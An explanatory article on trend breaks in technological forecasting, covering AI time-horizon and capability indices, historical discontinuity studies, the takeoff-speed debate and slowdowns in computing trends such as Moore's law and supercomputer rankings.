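# Trend breaks and long-run extrapolation in forecasting technological progress

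## What a trend break is and why forecasters disagree about it

Technological forecasting is predicting what a technology will be able to do, or what it will cost, at a later date. Much of it starts from a metric, a quantity that people can measure repeatedly in the same way, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the price of a solar panel, or the rating of the best chess program. A trend is a regular pattern in how a metric has changed over time. Extrapolation means fitting a line to the past values and extending it beyond the latest one. The forecaster can then read off the value to expect on a given date, or the threshold date, when the metric should reach a given level.

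Long-run extrapolation depends on a pattern continuing. A trend break is any lasting departure from that pattern, and people who forecast artificial intelligence have argued since at least 2008 about whether to expect one.

Many technology metrics grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. On an ordinary axis, this growth makes a curve that looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward, which is hard to judge by eye. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A metric that is H₀ today and doubles every d months needs log₂(H/H₀) doublings to reach H, which will take d × log₂(H/H₀) months.

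### Two measures of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and the model usually finishes much faster. It does not cover everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

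The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months.

Equal distances on this plot represent equal ratios of human time, but may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a series of models improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would rise faster through the range where difficulty barely increases, and this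 would look like a trend break on the plot.

The level of the line is also less certain than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which moves a threshold date by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months.

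The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the method, which resembles the one educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α that governs how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on the benchmark with the steeper slope and 59% on the other.

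Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Points are meaningful only in comparisons, such as the difference between two models or the slope in one period against the slope in another. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI is therefore roughly logarithmic, and steady exponential growth in the time horizon would appear as a straight line on an ordinary ECI axis.

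### Jumps, changes of slope and plateaus

A jump is a one-off gain that puts a metric ahead of its trend, after which progress returns to the old rate. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, calls this a "discontinuity" and measures its size as the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain. In one record of chess programs, the best rating jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts leaves out metrics that start from zero because their discontinuities are uninformative. For example, the first scooter of a new make would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters.

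The size of a jump measured in years of progress depends on how fast the metric was already improving. If a metric doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is a factor of about 145,000, enough to extend a one-hour time horizon to about seventy years of full-time work. The same ten years is only a doubling for a metric that doubles every decade.

A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress, and its estimated date is called the breakpoint. One much-discussed possible cause is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI Impacts notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would come only a little faster than the one before, though it might look much like one from outside. In the terms used here, it is a slope that keeps changing.

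A plateau, a period in which the metric stops improving, is the hardest kind of break to predict from the data, because the first part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a levelling-off curve to the time horizon. With no slowdown yet in the record, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Smooth past growth is therefore poor evidence about whether a ceiling exists or where it would be.

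### What each kind of break does to a date

Suppose the best time horizon is now 1 hour and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes about 7.3 doublings, or 51 months if the doubling time is seven months. If the doubling time shortens to four months today, the wait falls to 29 months. If the horizon instead jumps fourfold today and then keeps doubling every seven months, the wait is 37 months, because the jump saves two doublings, or 14 months.

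For other thresholds the same calculation gives:

| Threshold | Doublings from 1 hour | Months at a 7-month doubling time | The same after a fourfold jump | Months at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| 25 hours | 4.6 | 33 | 19 | 19 |
| 160 hours | 7.3 | 51 | 37 | 29 |
| 2,000 hours | 11.0 | 77 | 63 | 44 |

The jump brings the date forward by 14 months in every row. The change of slope saves three months per doubling, so it saves 9 months on the way to 8 hours and 33 months on the way to 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work). The jump matters more for thresholds up to about 25 hours, after which the change of slope matters more. A plateau that lasts a year before progress resumes at the old rate has the opposite effect of a jump, delaying every later date by twelve months. If the plateau never ends, the delay isn't fixed, because the metric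 may never reach the threshold.

This is why it matters which kind of break a forecaster has in mind. Someone who expects a fourfold jump next year and someone who expects none will disagree by 14 months about when each distant threshold will be reached, a small gap in a twenty-year forecast. Two people who disagree about the slope may nearly agree at first and then diverge further with every doubling.

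Real data rarely show which kind has occurred, at least at first. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, made in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and extending the trend of a little under two doublings a year gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Suspecting that the doubling time had shortened, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Taken at face value, that was nearly nine months of progress at a seven-month doubling time, but the model came out only two and a half months after the previous leader, which implies a jump of about six months. However, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the bottom of that range there was no jump. Cotra still judged the January forecast much too low.

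A larger candidate for a trend break appeared in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its models' scores on that index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the central figure quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR interprets this as an acceleration and attributes most of it to AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders can check little of that reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

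A metric that improves at 1.9 times its old rate for one year ends up 0.9 years ahead of trend. A single jump of 0.9 years, then a return to the old rate, would put it in the same place. Five years later, the metric would still be 0.9 years ahead if it had jumped once, but 5.4 years ahead if the faster rate had continued.

### Where the dispute comes from

The argument about AI goes back to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades, as industry had done, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the gradual view in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds", and he and Yudkowsky debated it at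 length in 2021.

World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano predicted that it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He was therefore predicting an enormous trend break, from growth of about 3% a year to about 19%, followed by another. He doubted that growth would jump straight to the fastest rate, arguing that a slightly worse version of a powerful technology usually comes first. Yudkowsky thought that AI could be like the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version. Neither was certain, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

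Historical examples did not resolve the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano cited ships, chess programs and the growth of economies, while Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an event occurred, so its usefulness depends on which cases are counted as comparable. AI Impacts considers the base rate of large jumps very low for technology in general and finds no convincing argument that AI is an exception, but it calls the question open.

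Whether a trend break appears can also depend on the metric. Yudkowsky complained that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once someone has found the right quantity to plot, and still be abrupt by the measures people cared about at the time. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in a fourth, whose short earlier record would make a break hard to detect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's time horizon would suggest, and that the gap is widening. If so, a forecaster could extend METR's trend correctly and still be wrong about what AI can do in real work.

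METR has started to address this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found continued exponential growth on some capabilities but weaker performance on work that calls for judgment.

This disagreement leaves three questions that people often treat as one. The first is how often trends in technology, computing and AI have broken. The second is how much a likely break should change a forecast for next year, and how much it should change a forecast for twenty years out. The third is what money or plans two people who still disagree could stake on the answer, so that one of them would eventually lose something.

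## How often technological trends have broken

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts collected records of past technologies, from pyramids to superconductors, to find out how often progress jumps. The investigation measures each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, so jumps in building height and telegraph speed can be counted together.

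### Turning a record into years

The researchers first choose a metric. One invention can affect several. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton, might have raised the pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, or the value of cotton cleaned for a given cost. A jump in one might not show up in the other.

Next, AI Impacts calculates the past rate of progress, using only the data from before the new record. It judges whether the curve so far looks linear or exponential and where the current trend began, then takes the average progress between the first and last points of that trend (AI Impacts, 2019). It reconsiders the trend at every new point, so a few years of surprisingly fast progress can become the trend against which it measures the next record.

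The conversion into years is simple:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last value

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the researchers do the same calculation with logarithms. Because they subtract the elapsed time, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once counts as a jump of zero, since the metric has only returned to the old trend line.

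In the last step, a researcher judges whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that do "robust". This judgment is needed because, when the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point may fall far from the best-guess line without being very surprising. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years, and calls those of at least a hundred years "large".

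### What AI Impacts found

The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress, and 12 (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust. Of the 88 jumps found, 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced those 14. One event can affect several metrics. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic increased the speed at which both passengers and military payloads could cross it.

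| Event | Metric | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
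| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

AI Impacts calculated the rate of large robust jumps for each trend and averaged those rates, which gave 0.001 jumps per year. If that rate were constant, the chance of a large robust jump in a given trend would be 0.1% for next year and 2% for the next twenty years. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.0002 jumps per year, because a few records go back thousands of years with very little data. Most of the jumps date from after 1800, which suggests a higher rate for modern technologies,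 though Katja Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the later data are also better.

Large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

### Two jumps and two near misses

The biggest jump in the table came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an increase of just over 11 more doublings, which is about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. That estimate uses rounded figures. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and the result stays above 3,000 under the other trend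 assumptions tested.

The same page finds no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, while the early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 with the cost of the whole bomb programme included. The comparison is rough because the nuclear figure covers the entire bomb and the TNT figure only the explosive. Still, these figures give no reason to call 1945 a trend break in cost. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, so those metrics may advance in many small steps.

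The wider sample fits this idea. Sixteen of the 38 trends were in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the main goal of the work. These 16 trends contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, were closer to the main goal. They had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

The transatlantic telegraph is in the table partly because the metric is narrow. Until 1858, messages crossed the ocean by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours and failed within six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. A ship would have been faster than the first cable for messages over about 1,400 words. The metric also excludes the land telegraph, which was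 already in use, so the record jumped only when a cable could span the ocean.

Grace describes the same mechanism in the first non-stop Atlantic flight. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of the ocean liners, but it could not fly far enough to compete with them. Aeroplanes then got faster every year without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 one had the range to cross, and it did so about four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster who also plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes could have foreseen this jump, which would have astonished anyone following only the liners. Grace thinks the same is true of the first intercontinental missile.

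Neither of the two AI cases in the investigation contained a jump of ten years' progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and finds that its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose along a nearly straight line. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress, slightly less than the estimate given earlier. It was partly due to a change in the testing, since some programs had moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program appeared.

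AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and is widely remembered as a breakthrough, was about three years ahead of the previous trend. The best entry mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 26% in 2011, according to teaching slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025). AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. That one-year drop of 9.6 percentage points would have taken a little over four years at the 2010–2011 rate of 2.2 points a year. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gets three years, or four using the logarithm of the error rate and six using the reciprocal.

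This is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. The earlier trend consisted of two contests. The raw error rate was also already falling quickly and could not go below zero, so even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead of the trend. Fast-moving metrics are unlikely to appear in the table. The fourfold jump in METR's time horizon discussed earlier would count as 14 months of progress, far below AI Impacts' lower cutoff, but it would matter a great deal to someone forecasting the next two years.

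### Why 32% is an upper bound

AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, gathering around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It had not finished investigating about fifty of them. AI Impacts says its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, so it treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for technology trends in general.

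This estimate of how often trends break is rough because some trends covered only short periods, and a longer search might have found more jumps in them. Also, four of the ten events in the table come from three metrics of transatlantic speed, so there are fewer than ten independent examples.

Errors in the data are probably a smaller problem. Grace expected many mistakes in the details, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events. One of the case studies, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), still had known errors in 2023, though the group thought that correcting them probably wouldn't change its finding of no jumps.

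### Sempere's sample of fifty technologies

A base rate is better estimated from technologies that nobody picked for their jumps. In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies, including aviation, candle making, condoms and roller coasters, from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology whose editors were presumably not thinking about trend breaks. He judged whether each technology had jumped, and by how much, mostly from its Wikipedia article. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) contains his coding row by row.

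Of the 50 technologies in Sempere's sample, 19 probably had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, so 24% of the sample had a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this to a 10% chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at some point in its history.

To estimate the yearly rate, he took the technologies with a big jump, excluding printing, and counted the years to the first big jump from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, so he put the rate at roughly 1% a year for technologies that have a big jump. Multiplying by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for a technology about which one knows nothing else, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The components behind the two figures differ, which makes the agreement less impressive.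 AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 32% of its trends, and those trends had a rate of about 0.2% a year.

The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years. Sempere warned that using their average as a constant yearly chance ignores the possibility that jumps cluster soon after an invention or never come in the first few years.

For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance that there is a large robust jump and, if there is one, a 2% chance each year that it happens. This gives a probability of 0.6% for the next year and about 10% for the next twenty, up from 0.1% and 2% before the adjustment. He said he had no principled derivation for these numbers and drew on his experience as a forecaster. He raised them partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. Other forecasters replied that GPT-3 had stayed on the trend set by earlier models in how well it predicted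 text. Sempere also noted that his probabilities might hold only while humans do the research, which is a serious limit on a twenty-year forecast.

### Objections to these counts

One objection to Sempere's sample is that a single person coded it, without measurements. He coded aviation as a big jump "with the Wright brothers" because he judged them more analytical and capable than their predecessors. When AI Impacts plotted airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, it found only one jump of more than ten years of progress, in 1956. Sempere also listed the transistor as a possible big jump, but a critic pointed to data in which the cost of computation fell at almost the same rate before and after the introduction of the type of transistor Sempere had in mind.

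Sempere accepted that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgments. He did not insist on numbers because good data exist for only some technologies, and a count of measurable jumps may miss important ones. AI Impacts, for example, does not classify the fall in book prices after the European printing press as large and robust, because the earlier price trend is too unclear.

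Some of the difference arises because AI Impacts' method needs an earlier trend to compare a new record with, whereas several of Sempere's big jumps, such as powered flight, introduced something that did not exist before. Such new abilities are common, but they don't show that an established trend is likely to jump.

Another dispute concerned the breadth of the categories. Robotics contains many technologies and condoms only a few, so a big jump somewhere in robotics should be likelier even if every individual technology has the same chance. On this view, Sempere's 24% is too high for any single metric. He divided his list to check, and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the others. But with only five big jumps in one group and seven in the other, the check could easily have missed a real difference. Similarly, a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in the history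 of AI is compatible with a 5% chance of one just as AI reaches human-level ability.

The broadest criticism, which extends Yudkowsky's complaint about smoothness in hindsight, is that anything can look continuous with enough metrics to choose from. Coronavirus case numbers followed a smooth curve, yet the pandemic surprised most governments. A critic who made this argument thought it better to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere replied that he had not treated abrupt changes as continuous. Radar improved gradually over several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump, partly because it made German submarines much less effective. He added that if he had been too willing to see continuity, the true share of big jumps would be even higher than 24%.

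AI Impacts' own data give this criticism some support. The researchers usually treated the growth curve of British warships as a series of linear or exponential trends, which produced 11 jumps in one measure of size and six in another. Grace notes that a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, removes all of them and shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump from 400 years of progress to about 11 or 13. The same hyperbola predicted ships of unlimited size within a couple of decades, but it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. A forecaster has to choose the curve beforehand, so finding a smooth one afterwards doesn't help. The explosives case is different, because cost was a sensible measure to track before 1945.

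### Plateaus

Breaks in the opposite direction, where progress stops, seem to be much more common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looks at 11 series and finds 18 plateaus, which last 21 years on average. The periods of progress between them average 20 years. The longest bridge span did not increase for 45 years after 1937. The highest altitude reached by a person has not increased since 1970. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, and then progress stopped for 19 years. The record temperature for superconductors stopped rising in 1988, a year after the jump in the table, and did not rise again for 27 years.

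Taken at face value, the series spent about 45% of the time on a plateau. Progress stopped 18 times in about 460 years of improvement, so an improving metric had about a 4% chance of stalling each year. If that chance stayed constant, a metric would be more likely than not to plateau within twenty years.

These numbers are less reliable than the count of jumps. The researchers identified plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis, and two of the 18 are periods when growth in the energy of particle accelerators slowed but did not stop. The cutoffs also differ greatly. Five flat years count as a plateau, while a large jump must equal a century of progress. The plateaus also have different causes. Some designs had reached their best possible version, and several plateaus fall in the Second World War, when research moved elsewhere.

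### What the jump rates leave out

The method for counting jumps compares a new record only with past progress, so the table includes some events that began a steeper trend. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, gives the best explosive of 1960 as 5 million times as powerful as TNT, up from 4,500 times in 1945. That is a doubling about every 18 months, compared with every 500 years before the war. AI Impacts finds that growth in the record temperature of superconductors sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year around the time of the ceramic in the table.

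Looking quickly through the 38 trends, Grace counted 15 with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a warning that the rate may have changed too, though Grace said someone should check the observation before relying on it. The figure of 0.001 a year includes a change in rate only when the change begins with a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164, but AI Impacts counts no jumps when it treats the whole record as one linear trend.

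## Breaks in computing trends

Engineers have measured the speed and price of machines for decades, so computing is a good place to look for changes in a trend's slope, which AI Impacts' count of jumps mostly leaves out. Expressing change as a yearly multiple makes the records comparable. For example, a quantity that grows 1.5-fold a year doubles in about 20 months.

### The cost of computation since 1850

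*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record, with prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the desktop PC. Its unit is the computing power of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The price of one unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

Nearly all of the fall came after the 1940s. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the price and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that, which gives these rates:

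| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.006-fold |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84-fold |

A separate test put the most likely year of the first break at 1944, though the years on either side fit the data almost as well. Around then, relays and vacuum tubes were replacing gears and levers. The prewar data are poor, and estimates for a single machine can differ by a factor of three. But an error that large at one end of a 95-year record would change the growth rate by only about one percentage point a year, so it can't explain the break.

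Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. Nordhaus could not settle when the slowdown between them began or what caused it.

That slowdown would have badly misled a forecaster in 1985. Extending the growth rate of the previous ten years would have predicted about 75 times as much computing per dollar by 2005, and extending the average rate since 1945 would have predicted about 1,400 times as much. Based on Nordhaus's fitted rates, the actual figure was about 700,000 times as much.

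The series joins several different tests of speed, so its slope could have drifted. To check this, Nordhaus had a modern PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, and the result was within about 15% of the index. The choice of what to price affects the slope much more. Between 1969 and the mid-2000s, the US government's price index for computers fell less than half as fast as Nordhaus's price of computing power, partly because buyers were also paying for screens, disks and software.

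### Moore's law

Moore's law is a forecast of the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that this number would double every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to doubling every two years, or 1.41-fold growth a year.

Moore's law held for about fifty years, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026), the opening chapter of the standard textbook *Computer Architecture*. The newest Intel processor in the book's 2010 edition had 1.17 billion transistors. Under Moore's law, the count would have reached about 106 billion by 2022, but Apple's M2 chip of that year had 20 billion. The actual count therefore doubled roughly every three years, growing about 1.25-fold a year.

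The size of the shortfall depends on the chips chosen. Nvidia's H100, a much larger AI chip that also came out in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, close to what Moore's law predicts. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Patterson, 2023) shows Intel's processors 15-fold behind Moore's 1975 forecast. Patterson also points out that a chip with twice as many transistors now costs more and uses more power. The break is therefore sharper in the price of computing than in the number of transistors on the biggest chip.

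### Processor speed and the end of Dennard scaling

For thirty years, shrinking transistors made them faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard explained why in 1974. A transistor's power use is proportional to f × C × V², where f is how often it switches, C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, C and V both fall by a factor of 1.4 and f can rise by the same factor. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip gives off as much heat as before.

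This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004 because lowering the voltage further made chips unreliable. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Designers stopped raising the switching speed and instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

Hennessy and colleagues trace processor speed since 1978. Speed grew 25% a year until 1986. Simpler instruction sets then let designers build processors that ran several instructions at once, and speed grew 52% a year until 2003. Growth slowed to 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 9% since then.

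Part of the slowdown after 2011 comes from the limits of using many cores. Under Amdahl's law, if a share s of a program has to run one step at a time, n cores can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n). When s is 10%, the program can never run more than ten times as fast as it does on one core, however many cores the chip has.

A forecast that extended the trend of 1.52-fold annual growth from 2003 would have been only 24% too high after one year. By 2022, the forecast gain would have been about 2,900-fold, while the actual gain was about 15-fold.

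Chipmakers knew about this break long before it was obvious in the data. Intel cancelled its high-performance single-core projects in 2004. In 2011, the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* still had to argue against the hope that the slowdown was an anomaly, citing manufacturers' plans and private conversations with them as well as the speed records.

The size of the latest break is still uncertain. A 2019 estimate put growth since 2015 at 3% a year, or a doubling every 20 years. The textbook now gives 9%, or a doubling every eight years, based on more data.

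### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) report in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that the speeds of the first and last machines on the list each grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008. Growth in the last machine's speed then slowed to 1.55-fold a year.

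Most of this change came from buyers expanding their machines more slowly. The number of processor chips in a new machine grew 1.29-fold a year until 2008, but only 1.07-fold a year afterwards. The speed of each chip grew 1.45-fold a year both before and after 2008, so someone studying only chip technology would have missed the break. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in machine speed of 1.87-fold a year before the break and 1.55-fold a year after it.

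Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines slowed about five years later. The total rose 1.82-fold a year from 1993, when it was 1.17 teraflop/s, or trillion calculations a second (TOP500, 2018), to November 2013, when it was 250,000 teraflop/s (eWeek, *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*). It has since grown by an average of 1.40-fold a year, reaching 19.57 million teraflop/s in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). At the earlier rate, the total would now be about 30 times as high.

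The total held up longer because governments kept buying very large machines after commercial buyers had slowed down, as Strohmaier explained to The Next Platform, a trade publication. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found no definitive cause for the later slowdown but suspected that limits on electricity were responsible. The highest power draw of any single machine had risen about ninefold in ten years, and a centre that has used up its power supply must build a new facility or wait for more efficient chips. Owners were also keeping their machines three times as long as in 2008.

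Short stretches of this record are a poor guide to its long-run growth rate. In the six months to June 2026, the list's total performance rose by 25%, from 14.99 to 18.74 million teraflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). One new Chinese machine, LineShine, accounted for more than half of the increase. In the next six months, the total rose by only 4.4%, and 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest ever.

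The organisers attribute the drop to chips going to AI data centres, whose owners mostly don't enter the ranking, as ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports. They do not think technology is slowing down. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster using the TOP500 to track the world's computing power would therefore find a slowdown while that power was growing unusually fast.

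### Graphics processors and AI training

Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Epoch AI fitted a single trend line to data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the calculations per second a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 1.32-fold a year. In 2019, AI Impacts had estimated a much slower recent rate for the same kind of calculation, tenfold in 17 years, but a rate of tenfold in five years for a less precise kind that is useful in AI.

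Training compute, the amount of computation developers use to train the largest AI models, has grown much faster, mainly because developers spend more. In "AI and Compute" (2018), OpenAI reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.6-fold a year. OpenAI later added that it had doubled about every two years before 2012.

If the 3.4-month doubling had lasted eight more years, training compute would have risen about 300-million-fold. Epoch AI has since estimated growth of about fivefold a year, which gives about 400,000-fold over eight years. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year and by about 800 after eight.

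The faster pace had depended on changes that could happen only once. In 2012 researchers typically trained a model on a handful of GPUs. By 2017 they had learned to use hundreds of chips at once, some of them designed for AI. After that, faster growth mostly meant buying or renting more chips. If a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing each year as the year before, spending must grow almost ninefold a year for compute to grow 11.6-fold. At that rate, spending on a training run would have grown from $1 million in 2018 to more than $30 trillion in 2026.

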